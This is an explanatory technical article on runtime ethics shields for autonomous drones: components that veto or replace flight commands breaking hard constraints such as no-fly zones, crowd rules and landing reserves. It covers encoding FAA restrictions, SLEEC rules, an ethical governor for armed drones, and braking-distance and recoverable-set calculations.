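# Runtime ethics shields for autonomous drones: vetoing actions that break hard constraints

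## How a runtime shield fits into an autonomous aircraft

An autonomous drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board whose software chooses at least some of its movements. The software may be a route planner, a neural network trained on recorded flights, or a language model that turns a request into flight commands. Any of these can propose an action that is illegal or would hurt someone. A runtime ethics shield is an added component that checks each proposed action during the flight, before the motors respond, and blocks or replaces any that would break a fixed rule. Typical rules keep the aircraft out of closed airspace or away from people on the ground.

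The proposer is the person or system that suggests the next action. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports flight tests in which a runtime shield supervised a human pilot in an F-16 and changed the pilot's inputs only when they would have broken limits on altitude, acceleration or airspace.

### From sensors to motors

Flight software on a small drone runs as a loop. In PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, an estimator combines sensor readings into a state estimate of the aircraft's position, speed and tilt. A controller compares that estimate with a setpoint, such as a target position or velocity, and computes a correction. A mixer translates the correction into commands for each motor and keeps those commands within set limits. Most motion-sensor drivers take 1,000 samples and publish 250 updates per second, while the part of the software that steps through a mission runs considerably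 slower.

The autopilot is the onboard software that stabilises the aircraft and carries out accepted commands. Its controller tracks a bad setpoint as closely as a good one. Setpoints come from the proposer, which may run on a ground station or, for heavy computation such as image processing, on a second onboard machine called a companion computer. The PX4 hardware guide shows this computer linked to the flight controller by a fast serial or network connection.

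The shield goes between the proposer and the autopilot. In *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023) use a surveillance mission to show why. A tired or overloaded operator may forget a safety rule, the planning software may contain an error, and a faulty translation between message formats or a bad radio link may corrupt a correct waypoint. Checking the last command before it reaches the autopilot covers all of these faults, wherever they arise. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues require that the rules always hold once the shield has acted. They also require the shield to interfere only when it must and as rarely as it can, because the operator's commands may serve purposes that nobody wrote into the shield.

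Designers of a shield do not have to understand the main controller. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) notes that the shield's intervention does not depend on how engineers trained that controller, which is much of the appeal when the controller is a large neural network. But the shield and the controller often read the same state estimate, which limits this independence. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of safety in systems that learn to predict their surroundings, warns that a filter using the same corrupted camera stream or map as the planner can repeat the planner's error.

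*Aero-VPA* (Lee, 2026) tested this arrangement in simulation. A learned policy steered a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, through randomly generated forests, and a shield sat between the policy and PX4. The shield kept 15 seconds of depth-camera readings to account for trees that had passed out of view, and it adjusted velocity commands that led too close to a tree. Lee compared 180 missions with and without the shield. Crashes fell from 72.2% of missions to 22.2%, and successes rose from 21.1% to 52.2%. Timeouts also rose, from 2.8% to 23.3%, so part of the drop in crashes came from flights that ran out of time instead. The result is decent evidence that a shield in this position can make a poor policy safer, but it is weak evidence about fast delivery drones because the trees didn't move and mean speeds with the shield stayed below 1.4 m/s.

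### A blood delivery

In this example, a quadrotor carries blood to a hospital at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and can brake at 5 m/s². Its proposer suggests an action once a second, so the aircraft travels 20 metres between decisions. A zone closed to drones lies beside the route, and the shield stores the zone's boundary as a geofence, a line of coordinates that the aircraft must not cross.

The estimator supplies the aircraft's position and velocity, and the proposer outputs a command to fly to the next waypoint. The shield predicts the resulting path, finds that it stays clear of the closed zone, and passes the command on unchanged. The autopilot converts the command into setpoints, and the motors respond. A few seconds later, the proposer outputs a command to fly straight to the hospital, which would save a minute but take the aircraft through the closed zone. The shield blocks this command, which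 is called a veto. The shield's test does not include the time saved.

After a veto, another command has to reach the autopilot at once, because a full stop takes four seconds at this speed and a drone, as Lee puts it, "cannot pause in free space". In an override, the shield replaces the proposed action with one it selects, in this case perhaps the command to stay on the route. A fallback manoeuvre is an action prepared in advance for such moments, such as braking, turning away or landing. When a person sets the shield aside, this is called a human override.

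*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), an early paper on shields for learning systems, defines the shield as a short function. Let *W* be the set of states from which the system can still keep the rule whatever its surroundings do. If the proposed action *a* leads to a state in *W*, the shield outputs *a*. Otherwise, it outputs a fixed alternative *a′* that leads to a state in *W*. The paper also allows the proposer to send a ranked list of actions. The shield then passes on the first acceptable action and substitutes its own only if none is acceptable.

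### Hard and soft constraints

A hard constraint is a rule that no gain elsewhere can outweigh, while a soft constraint is one that designers may trade off against other aims. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Autili, Memon and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar distinction, taken from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, to an environmental monitoring drone. Aviation safety rules and airspace regulations are hard constraints. Soft constraints cover how much image detail to give up for the neighbours' privacy and how much disturbance to wildlife to tolerate. People have good reasons for answering these questions differently, and the right answers may change with the season.

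A shield suits hard constraints because they don't need to be weighed against other considerations. It could only ignore a soft constraint or treat it as absolute, and a drone that was absolutely forbidden to disturb birds might never be able to fly. Autili and colleagues want the affected people's preferences to be gathered and negotiated while the system runs, always within the limits set by the hard rules. The proposer, rather than the shield, would do this work.

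### Why a penalty in training is weaker

When training a policy by reward, an obvious alternative to a shield is to subtract points whenever the policy breaks the rule. Lee defines such a reward for the forest task, for use in analysis and comparison methods (the policy itself learned by imitation). At each step, the reward is minus the distance to the waypoint, less a fixed weight if the aircraft is in collision. This formula trades off crashing against arriving late. With a weight of 100, one step in collision lowers the total reward as much as a hundred steps spent one metre farther from the waypoint.

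When training penalises rule violations, a policy can sometimes score higher by risking one. Suppose a risky move earns 10 points and has a 1 in 200 chance of breaking a rule whose penalty is 1,000 points. The expected penalty is 5 points, so training favours the move. A policy that makes the move on a thousand flights will break the rule about five times and still outscore one that never makes it. In general, the move raises the expected score whenever the gain *G* exceeds *pM*, where *p* is the probability of a violation and *M* is the penalty. For any finite *M*, this is true if *p* is small enough.

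*SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, keeps hard constraints out of the reward for this reason. Making the penalty *M* enormous creates another problem, because it degrades the numerical conditioning of the reward signal. Next to a penalty of a billion points, the rest of the reward is nearly too small for the policy to learn from. *SARC* does not claim that a reward could never represent a constraint. *Position* (2025), a paper on constraints in deep learning, concedes that fixed penalties are often adequate in practice and are the natural choice for things one means to trade off, but it objects to using them for non-negotiable requirements.

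*Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (2026) compares three ways to handle a requirement when controlling a building's heating and cooling. The first penalizes violations with a fixed weight throughout training. The second raises the penalty during training for as long as the average violation exceeds a threshold, which limits the average but not the violation at any single step. Only the third works like a shield. It corrects the action before the building's equipment receives it, moving it into the set of actions that a model predicts will meet the requirement.

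For a drone, it matters whether a constraint holds at every step or only on average. *Towards Safe World Models* observes that a cap on expected cost can still allow a rare catastrophic trajectory. A drone that makes one incursion in a thousand flights may satisfy the cap, but that incursion can still endanger the people below.

A designer can use a penalty and a shield together, and a policy that has learned to avoid most violations will need fewer vetoes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, advises that when a shield replaces an action during training, the part of the system that estimates the value of actions should learn from the executed action, not only the proposed one. Otherwise the system credits the forbidden action with the results of the safe one that replaced it.

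### Checking the route before take-off

Autopilots already reject some missions on the ground. According to the *Mission Mode (Multicopter)* page of the PX4 user guide, the software checks a route against the stored geofences when the operator uploads it and again before the mission starts, and it will not start the mission if they conflict. Vetoing an action is least disruptive at this stage because an aircraft on the ground can wait.

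A route check is only as good as the data available when it runs. An advisory on GitHub records a fault in which the navigation software loaded the geofence after the route check had finished. Developers responded by repeating the check just before take-off. This helps when data arrive late, but not when a zone closes during the flight, a gust pushes the aircraft off its route, or a learned policy chooses its movements as it flies and so has no route to check. A shield tests every decision using the latest data, but it has to answer within a second, and after refusing an action it still has to handle a moving aircraft.

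### Other names for the same idea

"Ethics shield" is not a settled term, and related terms overlap in meaning. *Towards Safe World Models* tries to separate them. Under its definitions, a shield rejects or replaces an unsafe command, while a safety filter changes a command only as much as needed to meet a condition. Run-time assurance switches from a learned controller to a trusted backup when the system leaves its approved operating range.

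Other sources use these terms more loosely. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* defines runtime shielding as a kind of safety filter. The F-16 system in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* is called run-time assurance, but it makes minimal changes to the pilot's inputs, which the survey calls filtering. In aviation generally, run-time assurance means using a simple, trusted monitor to bound a complex function that engineers cannot assure directly.

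In machine ethics, *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) describes a rule-based governor, a module that receives every plan first and allows or disallows it. Work on armed robots, such as *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, uses the term "ethical governor". *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (2025) applies the same term to small civilian drones and adds a "Regulatory Auditor" that applies the US rules for such aircraft. Both modules operate while a language model is still reasoning about what to do, earlier than a shield does.

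*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone et al., 2026) distinguishes an ethics enforcer from a monitor, which detects violations but does not change the system's behaviour. This distinction matters more than the choice of name, because logging a violation does not change an aircraft's course.

### What makes a constraint ethical

A runtime shield enforces limits the same way whether they protect a motor or a bystander. A mixer's cap on motor commands is a hard constraint, but a purely technical one. A constraint is also ethical when it protects people outside the mission or determines whose interests take priority when they conflict.

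*Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated agent that must carry a package across a narrow bridge as fast as possible. If someone is standing on the bridge, the shortest path pushes that person into the water, so the agent has to wait. Waiting protects the person on the bridge but delays the package for its recipient. Vetoing the shortcut in the blood delivery involves the same kind of trade-off if the authorities closed the zone to protect a crowd, because a patient waits a minute longer so that the drone doesn't fly over strangers. A rule against hitting trees, written to protect the drone, doesn't put one person's interests against another's.

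Baum and colleagues object to handling these cases through a moral reward because it assumes that someone can put a number on the moral quality of an action and say how that number trades off against the task. Their "moral shield" filters the available actions instead. An earlier design they discuss, the "normative supervisor", also filters actions, but from a rule set fixed in advance. With either design, the aircraft does not calculate moral trade-offs in flight. Whoever wrote the rule made that judgement beforehand, by deciding that the package, or the patient, would wait.

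The bridge world also contains people who fall into the water and drown unless the agent pulls them out. Blocking harmful movements would not save them, so Baum and colleagues let the shield permit only actions that carry out the duty in force, which forbids walking past a drowning person. A no-fly zone is much simpler to enforce because the shield needs only a position and a boundary. For a duty of rescue, the shield needs a label for "drowning", a list of the actions that count as a rescue, and a ranking of duties for when somebody else is standing on the bridge.

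## Writing laws and ethical rules as constraints a machine can check

A shield needs a test that gives a definite answer for each proposed action. Laws and ethical principles are rarely written as such tests, so before the first flight someone has to rewrite them as conditions on things the aircraft can measure or look up. Even for a no-fly zone, which is mostly geometry, that person has to decide several details that the name doesn't specify.

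### A no-fly zone as data

In May 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airspace, proposed a new kind of zone called an Unmanned Aircraft Flight Restriction. The proposal, *Designation Restrict the Operation of Unmanned Aircraft in Close Proximity* (2026), would let the owners of power stations, refineries, prisons and other critical sites apply to restrict drones in the low airspace above them. The comment period closed on 6 July, and no final rule appears to have followed by early December, but the proposal is detailed enough to show what a zone would look like as a database record.

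| Field | What the proposal specifies | What a shield would compare with it |
|---|---|---|
| Polygon | One or more areas, all within the site's property line | The aircraft's latitude and longitude |
| Floor and ceiling | From the ground to 400 feet, or higher over tall structures | The aircraft's height above the ground |
| Active period | All year, or up to 290 consecutive days, always 24 hours a day | The date |
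| Exempt users | Five classes of licensed operation, under certain conditions | The operator's certificate, the radio identification and the notice to the site |
| Validity | Up to five years, with possible changes or early cancellation | The date of the last database update |

An aircraft violates the restriction when all of this is true:

*position inside polygon* AND *floor ≤ height ≤ ceiling* AND *start ≤ date ≤ end* AND NOT *exempt*

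Software can check whether the aircraft is inside the polygon by drawing a straight line outward from the aircraft's position and counting the edges it crosses. An odd number means the aircraft is inside.

The FAA kept the height and time limits simple so that pilots could follow them, which also makes them easier to code. A zone would have one ceiling throughout and would never switch on and off during the day. If the site's tallest structure is over 300 feet, the ceiling may rise to that structure's height plus 100 feet, rounded up to the next 50-foot step. A 310-foot chimney gives 410 feet, so the ceiling is 450. A 350-foot chimney gives exactly 450, and the wording is unclear on whether the ceiling stays there or rises to 500. The agency would have to settle such cases before publishing a zone's limits. The ceiling is measured from the ground, so an aircraft that measures altitude from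 sea level or from its take-off point needs a terrain map to convert the figure, and an error in the map shifts the ceiling.

The exemptions are the hardest part to store. A drone could legally cross a standard restriction if its operator belonged to one of the five licensed classes, it broadcast its identity by radio, the operator notified the site, and the crossing took the shortest practicable time. A stricter "special" restriction would generally require approval from both the FAA and the government agency using the site. One of the five classes depends on Part 108, a set of rules for flights beyond the pilot's sight. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that those rules were still under federal review on 3 December.

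If the closed zone in the blood delivery were a standard restriction, the correct verdict on the shortcut would depend on the operator's certificate and on whether anyone had notified the site. A shield that stored only the zone's polygon would block even a legal flight. "Shortest practicable time" is also hard to code. Software can compare the planned crossing with the fastest possible one, but a person has to decide how much extra time is still practicable.

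The FAA uses nearly the same case as an example. An applicant who knows that a hospital's drones carry blood or organs over the site would have to describe how a detour would affect the hospital, and could ask for a smaller zone to reduce that effect. The agency would consider this before approving the boundary, and intends to draw the "smallest practicable polygon" that meets the site's needs.

Zone data also go out of date. On 16 October 2026, *New Drone Restrictions In Place Along Southern Border* (Ryan, 2026) reported a new ban on unauthorized drone flights within one nautical mile (1.85 km) of the US-Mexico border. A shield using the previous month's database could have approved a flight through that strip without warning. Under the proposal, site owners would have to report changes within five business days, and the FAA would publish updates during the year. The proposal's cost estimate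 assumes more than 9,000 sites, so a drone's copy could soon be wrong about at least one of them. A sensible designer would add a rule about the data, such as refusing take-off when the database is more than a day old.

The FAA compares a restriction to a "virtual no trespassing sign". It would create a legal boundary but no physical or electronic one, although manufacturers could build the public database into their products. A shield that uses the database adds an electronic barrier by vetoing flight into the restricted area. This does not settle whether the law requires the aircraft itself to refuse.

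### Three safety rules as conditions

Rules that directly protect lives need more numbers, but their everyday wording includes very few. The values in the following examples are illustrative, not legal limits.

A drone should give way to crewed aircraft. One possible way to write this as a condition is that the drone must not stay on a path that will bring it within a horizontal distance *D* and a vertical distance *H* of a crewed aircraft during the next *T* seconds. If *r* is the other aircraft's position relative to the drone, *v* is its relative velocity and both aircraft hold their course and speed, they are closest at time −(*r·v*)/|*v*|². Suppose a helicopter is 2 km away and flying straight at the drone at 50 m/s, while the drone flies towards it at 20 m/s. They would meet in about 29 seconds. The shield intervenes now if *T* is 30 seconds, but only once the gap has shrunk to roughly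 1 km if *T* is 15 seconds.

An instruction to stay "well clear" may be enough for a human pilot, but it doesn't set values for *D*, *H* or *T*. It also doesn't specify whether the drone should turn, descend or land, or what it should do about an aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position.

A ban on flying low over crowds could be written as a rule that blocks an action if at least *N* people are within *R* metres of the point below the aircraft and the aircraft's height is less than *h*. It is hard to say how many people make a crowd. If *N* is 50, the shield blocks a path over 50 people but allows one over 49. Some legal thresholds are just as sharp but much easier to check. To qualify for a restriction in the category that covers amusement parks, a site would need at least 2.5 million visitors in the previous year, which an official can look up. A drone, however, has to count people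 from the air, and the count may change as it approaches.

"Over" also needs a definition. If the motors fail while the drone is flying at 20 m/s, 100 metres up, it falls for about 4.5 seconds and lands about 90 metres ahead, ignoring air resistance. Checking only the ground directly below would miss the people most at risk.

A rule against flying low over crowds has to define "low". The FAA notes that general flight rules typically set a minimum height of 500 or 1,000 feet, while the usual rules for small drones normally limit them to 400 feet. If a designer copied the minimum for crewed aircraft, no small drone could satisfy both limits, so the rule would ban them from flying over crowds at any height. That may well be the better rule, but the designer should choose it deliberately.

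A landing reserve is energy the aircraft keeps for landing safely. The shield could block any action that would leave the aircraft unable to reach a landing site with *R* minutes of flight to spare. Suppose *R* is 3, the battery will last 9 minutes, and the hospital is 6 km away. At 20 m/s the trip takes 5 minutes and leaves 4, so the shield allows it. A headwind of 10 m/s halves the drone's speed over the ground, so the trip would take 10 minutes. The battery would run out on the way, so the shield would block the trip.

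The rule therefore depends on a wind estimate, on how much capacity the battery has lost with age, and on a list of acceptable landing sites. It also needs an exception for emergency landings. The reserve exists for them, but a shield that blocks every action that uses the reserve would block them too.

### Prohibitions and obligations

The crowd rule is a prohibition, so it forbids some actions and allows all others. The give-way rule is an obligation, because it requires the drone to do something, usually before a deadline. A veto is enough to enforce a prohibition but not an obligation. If the proposer sends no new command while a helicopter approaches, the shield has nothing to veto, and the drone breaks the give-way rule by carrying on.

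A designer can deal with this by working backwards from the deadline. Suppose the drone has to be below 30 metres within 20 seconds and needs 12 seconds to descend. For the first 8 seconds, the shield can pass any action that still leaves enough time to get down. After that, it has to block everything except the descent. If the proposer doesn't propose a descent, the shield has to command one itself, so enforcing an obligation requires an override as well as a veto.

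The same division appears in the ethical governor, which engineers at the Georgia Institute of Technology designed for armed drones and demonstrated in 2009. The governor sits between the software that chooses the drone's behaviour and the hardware that carries it out. It suppresses attacks that would break the laws of war or the rules of engagement for the mission. Each rule is a record with these fields:

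| Field | Example or purpose |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Active | Yes |
| Short description | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | A ban on attacking cultural property, such as buildings dedicated to religion, art or science |
| Classification | A category that determines the order in which the governor applies rules |
| Logical form | Target identified AND target near a cultural landmark |

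The governor's verdict depends on each rule's logical form, its type and whether it is active. The rule's origin and descriptions let people see why the governor allowed or suppressed an attack. The governor's designers stored the laws of war separately from the rules for a particular mission, and they required "two-key" permission to change the stored laws.

For each proposed attack, the governor turns sensor readings and mission data into true-or-false statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone". It checks the prohibitions first. If the logical form of any active prohibition is true, it suppresses the attack. Otherwise it looks for an active obligation that requires force, such as an order to engage enemy convoys, and suppresses the attack if it finds none. With prohibitions *F*₁, *F*₂, … and obligations *O*₁, *O*₂, …, an attack has to satisfy

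NOT *F*₁ AND NOT *F*₂ AND … AND (*O*₁ OR *O*₂ OR …)

before it reaches a further check on harm to bystanders. This is a stricter default than that of an ordinary shield, which passes anything that no rule forbids.

When the governor suppresses an attack, it substitutes the null response, in which the drone uses no force. In the prototype, the drone then continued its mission. The governor also sends the planner a list of the constraints the attack failed to meet, so that the planner can look for an alternative, and the design includes a warning to the operator. The null response works because an aircraft that does not fire can keep flying as before, but a delivery drone whose next movement is vetoed may have no equally harmless default.

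The designers demonstrated the governor on a simulated fixed-wing drone. For the test, the drone's controller tried to attack every enemy target it identified. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery inside the permitted zone. The cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, so the governor suppressed the attack and sent the reason to the planner. In another scenario, an enemy convoy was close to a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor allowed an attack that spared both buildings but could still have killed the people in the taxi.

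The logic worked as intended in these staged scenarios, but they don't provide an error rate, and the designers described accurate identification of targets as a major assumption. Like the crowd rule, other rules depend on unstated numbers. A machine can't check whether something is "near a cultural landmark" until somebody chooses a distance. Somebody must also choose which harms to forbid outright. The rules forbid any damage to the hospital but treat harm to the taxi's occupants as something to keep low.

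### SLEEC rules

Rules for civilian robots often consist of a default followed by exceptions. The format for SLEEC rules, which cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements, supports this structure. In the version De Sanctis and colleagues use, a rule has a trigger, a response and any number of "unless" clauses, each with its own response. A response can include a delay, or a deadline with a backup in case the robot misses it. A rule can also be limited to a particular setting, such as mealtimes.

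A drone's duty to give way might look like this:

```
IF a crewed aircraft is approaching
THEN descend WITHIN 10 seconds OTHERWISE alert the operator
UNLESS people are below
    IN WHICH CASE move sideways
UNLESS a closed zone lies on that side
    IN WHICH CASE turn back
```

The order of the clauses matters because the formal definition makes each "unless" an exception to the clause before it. If people are below and the side is clear, the drone moves sideways. If people are below and a closed zone lies on that side, it turns back. If nobody is below, it descends, even if there is a closed zone to the side. That is fine here because the zone matters only when the drone is about to move sideways.

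This can also go wrong, for example if the author adds the last line "UNLESS the battery is below its reserve IN WHICH CASE land". The line applies only when someone is below, though it looks like a general safety clause. If nobody is below, a drone with a nearly empty battery will carry out the default response and only descend. To make the clause general, the author has to write it as a separate rule.

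One of the published rules, for a care robot whose patient isn't ready for a meal, seems to have this problem. By default, the robot reminds the patient to eat. The exceptions cover, in order, a patient who is asleep, one who is in REM sleep, and one at risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar), for whom the robot should alert a nurse. Under the formal definition, a patient who is at risk but awake gets only the reminder. De Sanctis and colleagues defend the ordering in a different rule, about exercise, where they want the robot to try encouragement before raising a health alarm. They leave severe physical problems in that case to the robot's main software.

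### Enforcing the rules on a robot

De Sanctis and colleagues built a system called SLEEC@run.time to enforce such rules while a robot operates. Its monitor converts sensor readings into the conditions that the rules mention, such as "too warm" for 26 °C or more. When a condition changes, the enforcer evaluates a formal model of the rules to determine which responses are due. An executor translates these into tasks, which take priority over the robot's existing plans. The developers can also test the model for contradictory responses, such as opening and closing the same door, but the test doesn't determine which rule should take priority.

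SLEEC@run.time responds to conditions, whereas the shields described so far examine each action the planner proposes. A rule can still express a ban as a response. For instance, one rule has the robot refuse to share a patient's data, and explain why, when the patient hasn't consented. But some conditions call for a correction only after the robot has entered an undesirable state, which De Sanctis and colleagues accept as long as a correction exists. That would be too late for a no-fly zone, so the rule has to trigger when the drone is predicted to enter.

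The case study had nine rules for a humanoid robot that helps people with diabetes exercise and keep to a diet in a rehabilitation centre. Four academics reviewed the rules and suggested changes, including an extra rule for patients who complain of being tired. All four had published on SLEEC methods, so their review is a reasonable check on how the rules were written but weak evidence that patients or nurses would agree with the rules.

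In 750 tests with random combinations of conditions, the system produced the expected response every time. The tests fed in the conditions directly, so they didn't show whether the robot could recognise a sleeping patient or a warm room. The expected responses also came from the same formal reading of the rules, so a badly ordered exception would have passed every test.

Enforcement added a delay of 76.1 milliseconds on average and 104 at most. Evaluating the rules took only 1.68 milliseconds of the average, and much of the rest was probably spent passing data between programs. A drone flying at 20 m/s covers 1.5 metres in 76 milliseconds and about 2 metres in 104. The blood-delivery shield checks one decision a second, so it could tolerate this delay if it left a suitable margin. The enforcement software ran on a workstation that communicated with a small wheeled robot over local Wi-Fi.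 A drone would need to carry the software on board or risk losing its shield if the radio link failed.

In De Sanctis and colleagues' tests on artificial rule sets with up to 1,200 clauses, evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. This is no obstacle for a few dozen rules, but it would be for a designer who wrote a separate rule for each of the 9,000 sites in the FAA's estimate. It would be much better to write a single rule about closed zones and use a geographic search to determine whether the aircraft is about to enter one.

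De Sanctis and colleagues also tested one of the rules on a real humanoid robot, which responded correctly. That prototype didn't yet implement delays or deadlines. Being a little late is often acceptable for a care robot, but a drone breaks the rule if it gives way to a helicopter too late.

Incomplete rules are a more general problem. The framework treats a situation as ethically acceptable when it triggers no rule, on the assumption that the rules cover everything relevant. If no rule covers flying beside a school playground, the enforcer does nothing.

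### Who decides which rules are hard

De Sanctis and colleagues designed their system so that people can replace its rules while the robot is running, for example to suit a new location or a user's preferences. This is useful for soft constraints but risky for hard ones, where something like the governor's two-key permission makes more sense.

Autili and colleagues argue for building systems around this division, with a "hard-ethics envelope" of laws and safety requirements and negotiation over people's preferences inside it. They argue that soft requirements have no single correct interpretation, even when stated explicitly. In their environmental monitoring example, residents might accept a drone's cameras over a nature reserve but object to them near homes. Developers can't settle every such question in advance, so Autili and colleagues want them to specify how the drone will collect preferences,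 detect conflicts and record its reasons, while leaving the preferences open. They also don't want negotiation to reduce privacy, fairness and sustainability to a single score.

So far this is a research agenda, not a working system. It leaves open how to represent people who are affected by the drone but take no part in the negotiation, how to prevent someone from manipulating the recorded preferences, and how to reach agreement fast enough to be useful in flight.

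A more basic objection is that someone still has to decide which rules are hard. Autili and colleagues largely take the envelope as given, but the FAA proposal shows how much judgement goes into drawing one. The FAA would weigh a site's vulnerability against the burden on other users of the airspace, and would also consider wildlife and places sensitive to noise. These look very much like the soft questions about the monitoring drone. Once the agency has answered them, the shield treats the resulting polygon as absolute. Even the general limits were open to debate, since the agency asked the public whether some zones should extend beyond the property line.

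Where the law gives no number, an engineer must choose one. The shield would then enforce the engineer's definition of a crowd as strictly as a boundary set by the government, although the two have very different standing. Most of the proposed restrictions would get at least 30 days of public comment, and all would expire within five years unless the FAA renewed them. The engineer's number could stay in the code for the life of the aircraft without anyone outside the company knowing.

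An envelope is still worth having despite this objection, because without fixed limits, negotiators could trade away the safety of people who weren't represented. But the objection is a good reason to keep the list of hard constraints short, and to record who chose each number and when someone must review it. The list will also differ from place to place. Autili and colleagues treat the privacy of people near the drone as negotiable, but if a country banned drones from filming homes, that concern would become a hard constraint there.

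## Predicting whether an action will lead to a violation

The shield has to check whether the drone could still avoid breaking a rule after it carries out the proposed action. The simplest shield would take a rule written as a condition on variables such as position and height, and test only whether the drone's next position meets that condition. This test comes too late for a moving aircraft, which can be in a legal position and already be flying too fast to avoid an illegal one.

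### Stopping in time

A drone that moves at speed *v* and brakes at a constant rate *a* travels *v*²/(2*a*) before it stops. For the blood-delivery drone, this is 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres. If the drone is flying straight at the closed zone and is just short of the boundary at one check, it is 20 metres inside by the next check, one second later. The shield then blocks the command, but the drone needs another 40 metres to stop, so it stops 60 metres inside the zone.

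Looking one second ahead helps only a little, because the drone needs 40 metres to stop. If the boundary is 25 metres away, the drone will still be 5 metres short of it after one second, so the shield allows the command. At the next check, the drone has only 5 metres left to stop, and it ends up 35 metres inside the zone. To prevent this, the shield should let the drone hold its speed for another second only if the boundary is at least 60 metres away, which covers the 20 metres it travels in that second and the 40 it needs to stop.

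Braking distance grows with the square of speed. With the one-second delay included, the same drone needs 20 metres to stop at 10 m/s, 60 metres at 20 m/s and 120 metres at 30 m/s.

Regulators use similar calculations to decide how much spare airspace an operator must leave around a planned flight. In FOCA's *How to apply for an Operational Authorisation* (2025), guidance from the Swiss aviation regulator, the margin for a multirotor includes one second of travel for reaction and a stopping distance of ½*V*²/(*g* tan *θ*). Here *θ* is the angle at which the drone tilts back to brake, and *g* tan *θ* is its braking rate at that angle while holding its height, so this is the same formula as *v*²/2*a*. Another 7 metres cover errors in position and in the map. In FOCA's worked example, a drone that flies at 10 m/s and tilts by 45 degrees needs 22.1 metres. By the same method, the blood-delivery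 drone would need 67 metres.

FOCA accepts a shorter reaction distance if an automatic system triggers the stop. The reduction depends on how often the system checks. If the blood-delivery shield ran ten times a second, the drone would travel 2 metres between checks instead of 20.

### Aircraft that cannot stop

A fixed-wing drone has to keep moving to stay in the air, so it avoids a boundary by turning. In a level turn at speed *V* and bank angle *φ*, the turning radius is *V*²/(*g* tan *φ*). At 25 m/s and 30 degrees of bank, the radius is about 110 metres. A drone flying straight at a boundary gets one radius closer before its path is parallel to the boundary, so it must start turning at least 110 metres away, plus 25 metres for each second of delay. FOCA uses the same radius formula, with a bank of at most 30 degrees. *Operational volume ground risk buffer and adjacent area*, from Britain's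 regulator, the CAA, also lists turn radius among the details that may partly determine a fixed-wing drone's margin.

A steeper bank gives a tighter turn but requires more lift. At 45 degrees the radius falls to 64 metres. In a level turn at bank angle *φ*, the wings have to produce lift equal to 1/cos *φ* times the aircraft's weight, which is 1.15 times the weight at 30 degrees, 1.41 times at 45 and twice at 60.

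The formula also ignores the time the aircraft takes to roll into the turn, as well as wind, which matters a lot for a slow aircraft. A 10 m/s wind blowing towards the boundary carries the drone forward throughout the 30-degree turn, bringing it about 190 metres closer instead of 110.

### The recoverable set as a game

The recoverable set, *W* in the definition of a shield, contains every state from which the aircraft can still avoid all future violations. Speed is part of the state, so the same position can be recoverable at low speed but not at high speed.

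A small game shows how to find this set. A drone flies along a row of cells with a closed zone at the end. Its state is the number of free cells ahead and its speed towards the zone in cells per turn. On each turn the drone may change its speed by one, up to a maximum of 3, and it can also back away at a speed of 1. It then moves that many cells, and the wind may push it one more cell towards the zone. The drone loses if it enters the zone, and the game assumes the worst possible wind.

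The calculation starts with every state in which the drone is outside the zone. In each round, it deletes any state from which the wind can force the drone into the zone or a previously deleted state, whatever the drone does. It stops when a round deletes nothing.

| Speed towards the zone | Free cells deleted in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Free cells needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, or backing away | none | none | none | 0 |
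| 1 | 0 | none | none | 1 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 2 | none | 3 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 5 | 6 |

The best move for a drone with 2 free cells and a speed of 2 is to slow to 1. This uses one cell, and a gust pushes the drone across the other. The drone is still outside the zone, but it now has a speed of 1 and no free cells, a state that round 1 already deleted. Round 2 therefore deletes the starting state as well.

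A shield can judge each action by looking up the states it could lead to in the finished table. Suppose the drone has 7 free cells and a speed of 2, and the proposed action is to speed up to 3. In the worst case, this leaves 3 free cells at a speed that needs 6, so the shield vetoes it. Holding a speed of 2 leaves at least 4 free cells where the drone needs 3, so the shield allows it. A test that checked only the drone's next position would have allowed both actions. Software can generate a shield from such a game.

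The result depends heavily on the wind the designer assumes. Without gusts, a drone at speed 3 needs only 3 free cells. If gusts could push the drone two cells a turn, no state would be recoverable, because the drone can back away by only one cell a turn. Other aircraft raise the same problem. A helicopter that flies at 50 m/s and deliberately chases a 20 m/s drone will catch it, so a shield that had to allow for this could never let the drone take off. The designer therefore has to rule out some behaviour as unrealistic, and the shield offers no guarantee if that behaviour occurs. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues point out that, in general, provable guarantees apply to the model and not to the actual system.

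### Continuous motion

Real aircraft move continuously rather than in cells. For continuous motion, *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (van Wijk, Daş and colleagues, 2025) defines a controlled invariant set as a set of states where some controller, working within the aircraft's physical limits, can keep the aircraft forever once it is there. The recoverable set is the largest controlled invariant set that contains no violation.

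When a drone is flying straight at a boundary, its state is in the recoverable set if *d* ≥ *v*²/(2*a*), where *d* is the distance to the boundary. At 20 m/s, the blood-delivery drone is inside the set at 41 metres and outside it at 39, though both positions are legal.

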